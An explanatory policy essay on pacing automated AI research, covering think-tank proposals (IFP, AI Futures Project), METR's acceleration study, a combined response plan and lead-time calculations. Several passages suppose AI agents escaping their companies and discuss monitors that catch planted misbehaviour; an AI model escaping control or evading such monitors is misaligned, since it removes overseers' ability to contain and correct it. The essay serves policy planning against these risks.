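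Decision-makers may also react to noise. Suppose a research team reviews its programme every three months, and a sound programme has a 10% chance of looking like a failure at each review. A team that changes course after any bad review has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of abandoning a sound programme within a year. If it waits for two bad reviews in a row, the chance falls to about 3%, but it will take at least three months longer to leave a programme that is failing. That delay is usually acceptable in research. It could be far too long for a hospital in an epidemic or a company whose AI agents have escaped, so either should take a small protective step at the first warning.

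## A combined plan for automated AI research

A small protective step at the first warning helps only if somebody has already chosen the step and decided who will take it. Automating AI research needs this kind of preparation. AI systems now write code, run experiments and monitor training at the companies that build them. Experts disagree about how soon these systems will do all of the research themselves, how much faster AI will then improve, and how dangerous that would be.

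In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. People now call this kind of control "pacing".

### The Institute for Progress report

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the letter's case in August 2026. It found good evidence that AI is taking over more of the work. The length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling about every seven months. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%.

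IFP found less evidence that automation is already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a faster trend, but benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI did not. Even full automation might only keep progress at its present rate if new ideas get harder to find or there isn't enough computing power for experiments. IFP considered the main dangers plausible but hard to measure. They include cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and too much power in the hands of one company.

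Its 23 recommendations cover seven areas:

- **Transparency:** Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and to report incidents.
- **State capacity:** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would get at least $84 million a year and place staff inside AI companies.
- **Risk management:** CAISI would write guidelines that include thresholds and if-then commitments.
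- **Verification:** Government and industry would develop ways to check what a data centre's chips are doing without exposing its secrets.
- **Resilience:** Agencies would use AI to repair flaws in widely used software, and spend $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens.
- **Competition with China:** Congress would tighten export controls on chips and the machines that make them, and make it easier to build power lines and data centres.
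- **Diplomacy:** The United States and China would work on common guidelines.

If automation someday justifies slowing down, IFP would have the government consider moving staff and computing power from the most dangerous research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP does not argue that automation already justifies this. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the report's lead writers are still unsure the move would do more good than harm.

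Most, but not all, of the recommendations are "low-regret". IFP asks whether each one would be cheap or useful if the risks turn out to be small, but a low-regret action must also be a good choice if they turn out to be large. New data centres might not meet the second condition, because they would give companies more computing power for automated research and nobody would readily abandon them once built.

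### Stronger proposals and a sceptic

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wants the government to do more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the group:

1. Order a temporary pause on making the most advanced models more capable.
2. Require companies to spend, for example, 70% of their computing power on serving outside users and 25% on safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results of that research.
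3. Let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
4. Set a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would enforce.

They would start with the simplest option and move towards the harder ones, choosing either the second or the third, but not both. The second resembles IFP's plan for moving resources, but gives specific numbers. It would leave 5% of computing power for everything else, including developing better models.

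The fourth option is their ideal, though they admit that judgements of risk are subjective and open to abuse. Their example limit, a 1% risk per month of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, is surprisingly loose. A company that stayed at the limit for a year would run a total risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%.

Lifland and colleagues think the government could begin pacing American companies with almost no preparation, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. IFP agrees that the government may be able to enforce domestic rules with existing technology. The two groups differ mainly on when to act. By December, Lifland was calling for a pause on AI research as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international deal (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

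Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and regards a pause as a blunder if the country that pauses later resumes in a worse position. Both criticisms have some merit here. IFP offers its example thresholds only as illustrations, and the AI Futures Project developed its options in about a week. But Leicht expects governments to try pacing anyway, and fears that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. Even people who hope the plan is never used therefore have a reason to prepare it.

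### The available signposts

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents had completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely around this average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

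These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they are not the share of all research that AI can do. Even that share would be a poor guide to speed. Suppose a project consists of steps that must happen in sequence, and AI does a share *a* of the work instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. Then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a)

If AI did 23% of the work, the project would go 1.3 times as fast. At 46% it would go 1.9 times as fast, and at 90% ten times. A modest rise in automation could therefore matter much more late in the process than it does now. OpenAI made a similar point about bottlenecks in an earlier post from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), saying that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of researchers' activity.

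OpenAI's record of pretraining loss has the advantage of going back to 2022. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham place the start of the faster decline in February 2026, but the record does not show the cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the decline should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

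Broader capability indexes don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Loss would not measure such differences.

METR's study of Anthropic comes closest to measuring the acceleration. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with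 clear answers, which may be easier to automate than the rest of research.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI research agents caused the speed-up. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, so Anthropic may have had the same jump later. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025.

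A doubling also leaves open what will happen next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the study as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it.

All three signposts measure how fast AI is advancing, but none measures whether people can still supervise it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks this deserves at least as much attention. A plan based only on speed could slow down a company whose safeguards were keeping up and leave alone a slower one whose safeguards were not.

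### One plan in a table

The table combines the five mechanisms into a plan for the US government. Entries that begin with a source's name come from that source. The others, including most of the lead times, are illustrative.

| Mechanism | Funded or watched | Signal | Prepared action | Lead time | Cost of undoing it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio funding | IFP: several ways to check how data centres use their chips | A method survives repeated attempts to cheat it | IFP: build it into a pilot data centre | 2 years | The money spent | IFP: a consortium led by CAISI and industry |
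| Threshold | Anthropic's policy: speed of AI progress | Anthropic's policy: twice the rate without AI's help | Lifland and colleagues: 70% of computing for outside users, 25% for safety | 3 months | Lost research time | Commerce Department |
| Reversible action | Escapes by AI agents | An escape that the company cannot explain within a day | Lifland and colleagues: a temporary pause, here for 30 days | 2 days | Idle equipment and lost time | Commerce secretary, advised by CAISI |
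| Milestone gate | How well monitors catch misbehaviour | They catch 300 of 300 planted examples | Let the new model do AI research | Amodei: a wait of 60 to 90 days | Withdrawing the model and rechecking its work | Licensed outside testers |
| Pivot | Lifland and colleagues: capability of the companies' models | No slowdown six months after the computing rule begins | Lifland and colleagues: allow only models at least nine months old to do AI research | 6 weeks | Switching back | Commerce Department, after outside review |

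Each row's measure supports the others. The pause gives officials time to introduce the computing rule, and they use the gate to determine when a new model is safe to put to work. If the rule has little effect, the pivot replaces it with one they have already drafted. Verification would let the United States extend any of these measures to other countries.

### A threshold with no prepared action

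Suppose officials had agreed on the threshold but not on the response. When progress reached twice its normal rate, they would have to design a response, argue about it and find the legal authority to impose it. That could easily take 18 months instead of three. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take that long to start even after Congress passed it.

The other rows could not make up for the gap. Officials would have to renew the 30-day pause about 18 times, and each renewal would give opponents a chance to end it. The pivot would be useless because there would be no policy in force to replace.

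This could happen. When IFP reported in August, the government and the companies had not agreed on any guidelines for a sudden acceleration. By November, Cotra had concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. The guidelines IFP wants from CAISI would fill much of the gap, since they would cover how to move researchers and computing power while keeping the companies commercially viable. Someone would still need the authority to put them into effect.

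### A pause that rivals ignore

IFP estimates that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones, which a federal rule would not cover. How long that lead would survive depends on the difference in speed:

months until the lead is gone = lead / (rival's speed − own speed)

If China continues at full speed, an eight-month American lead would last eight months under a full American pause and 16 months if the US slowed to half speed. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and would have less advanced models to copy or steal. If that cut China's speed by a quarter, the lead would last almost 11 months under a full pause and 32 months at half speed.

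IFP hopes tighter export controls and better security could extend the lead to more than two years. Tighter controls might also make China less willing to cooperate. Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, so even a two-year lead would be too short without an international deal.

Such a deal depends on the first row of the table. Governments are unlikely to trust one another's promises if they cannot check them. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on verification. If a method takes two years to develop and the lead lasts eight months, the work has to start well before any pause. Otherwise governments would have to rely on intrusive inspections and their intelligence agencies.

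The methods also need to have different weaknesses. Power meters and similar sensors can distinguish training from ordinary use, but a data centre might defeat them all by disguising one as the other. Spot checks, which rerun a sample of the computations to see whether the results match, would not share that weakness.

### Progress faster than the lead time

As with hospital admissions, faster growth calls for an earlier threshold. Suppose officials set theirs 12 months of normal progress before the point where they expect danger. The next table shows how many months' worth of normal progress would occur while they put their response into effect.

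| Lead time | Normal pace | Twice the pace | Five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 18 months | 18 | 36 | 90 |

With a three-month lead time, the response arrives in time if progress runs at twice the normal pace, but not at five times. Cutting the lead time to two months would fix that. With an 18-month lead time, the response is late even at the normal pace.

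Slowing progress can provide some of the missing time, but many measures add less time than their length suggests. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much three of them would delay the full automation of AI research. A 60-to-90-day wait before each improved model could do research would delay it by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low, and all of them are uncertain.

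By these estimates, even the longest wait would be shorter than the three months that the computing rule requires. Officials could prepare the rule further in advance, or use the 30-day pause as well. They also need defences already in place against dangers that grow quickly. IFP estimates that AI's cyberattack abilities double about every five months, so they would grow 12-fold in 18 months.

### The staff and authority to respond

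*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), identifies three capacities the US government would need. They correspond closely to the columns of the plan. Situational awareness lets officials see and interpret the signals, agile policymaking gives them actions they can take quickly, and incident response lets them contain harm that has already begun.

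CNAS found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a few companies and that the government was struggling to keep up. Companies shared information voluntarily, and CNAS expected this to become less reliable as they had more to lose by being open. It recommended writing contingency plans now, including one for making disclosure and testing compulsory, and holding regular exercises in which officials and companies rehearse an emergency together.

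Those exercises could replace some of the guesses in the plan's lead-time column. CAISI could announce a fictional escape, then measure how long it takes companies to report it, officials to agree on a pause and engineers to carry it out. If a step that should take two days took two weeks, the government would learn this without waiting for a real emergency.

IFP's proposed $84 million budget for CAISI would pay for 184 staff, but it is small by the industry's standards. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI agents a day. At that rate, $84 million would cover agents for only about ten researchers for a year. IFP calls the sum a minimum. It thinks independence matters more than size, and wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet.

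Like the advocates of radical optionality, both think tanks would build this capacity before imposing heavy restrictions. A larger agency brings some danger of misuse, and one of IFP's criteria is to avoid creating a regulator that a few companies could use to their advantage. Publishing the thresholds and limits of each emergency power would help, because outsiders could then see when officials had acted outside them.

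### Simulating many futures

Simulation has influenced arguments about AI policy, such as Lifland's case for a longer wait, but there is little sign that it has shaped the policies themselves as it has shaped water planning. Most AI policy simulations estimate when something will happen, or how long one measure would delay it. Robust decision making would instead test a whole plan against thousands of possible futures.

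This is needed because forecasts vary so much. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model to predict when AI will outperform top human experts at nearly all white-collar work. The predicted date is February 2029 if AI is slow to learn which measured gains are useful in the real world, and June 2027 if it learns this quickly. Planners who cannot tell which assumption is right can test their plan against both.

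The table of lead times is a small example of the method. The response arrives too late in four of its nine futures, and three of those four have an 18-month lead time. Preparing the response in advance would therefore help more than a better forecast of the pace. A full analysis would also vary the American lead, the quality of verification, and whether officials act when they are supposed to. Existing software for this includes the free EMA Workbench.

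Building the model would be the difficult part. Many of the relationships are disputed, such as how far a shortage of computing power would slow automated research, and AI companies keep much of the relevant data secret. If several think tanks used the same model, anything it left out could cause all their plans to fail together. They would do better to build a few models separately and compare the futures in which each plan fails.
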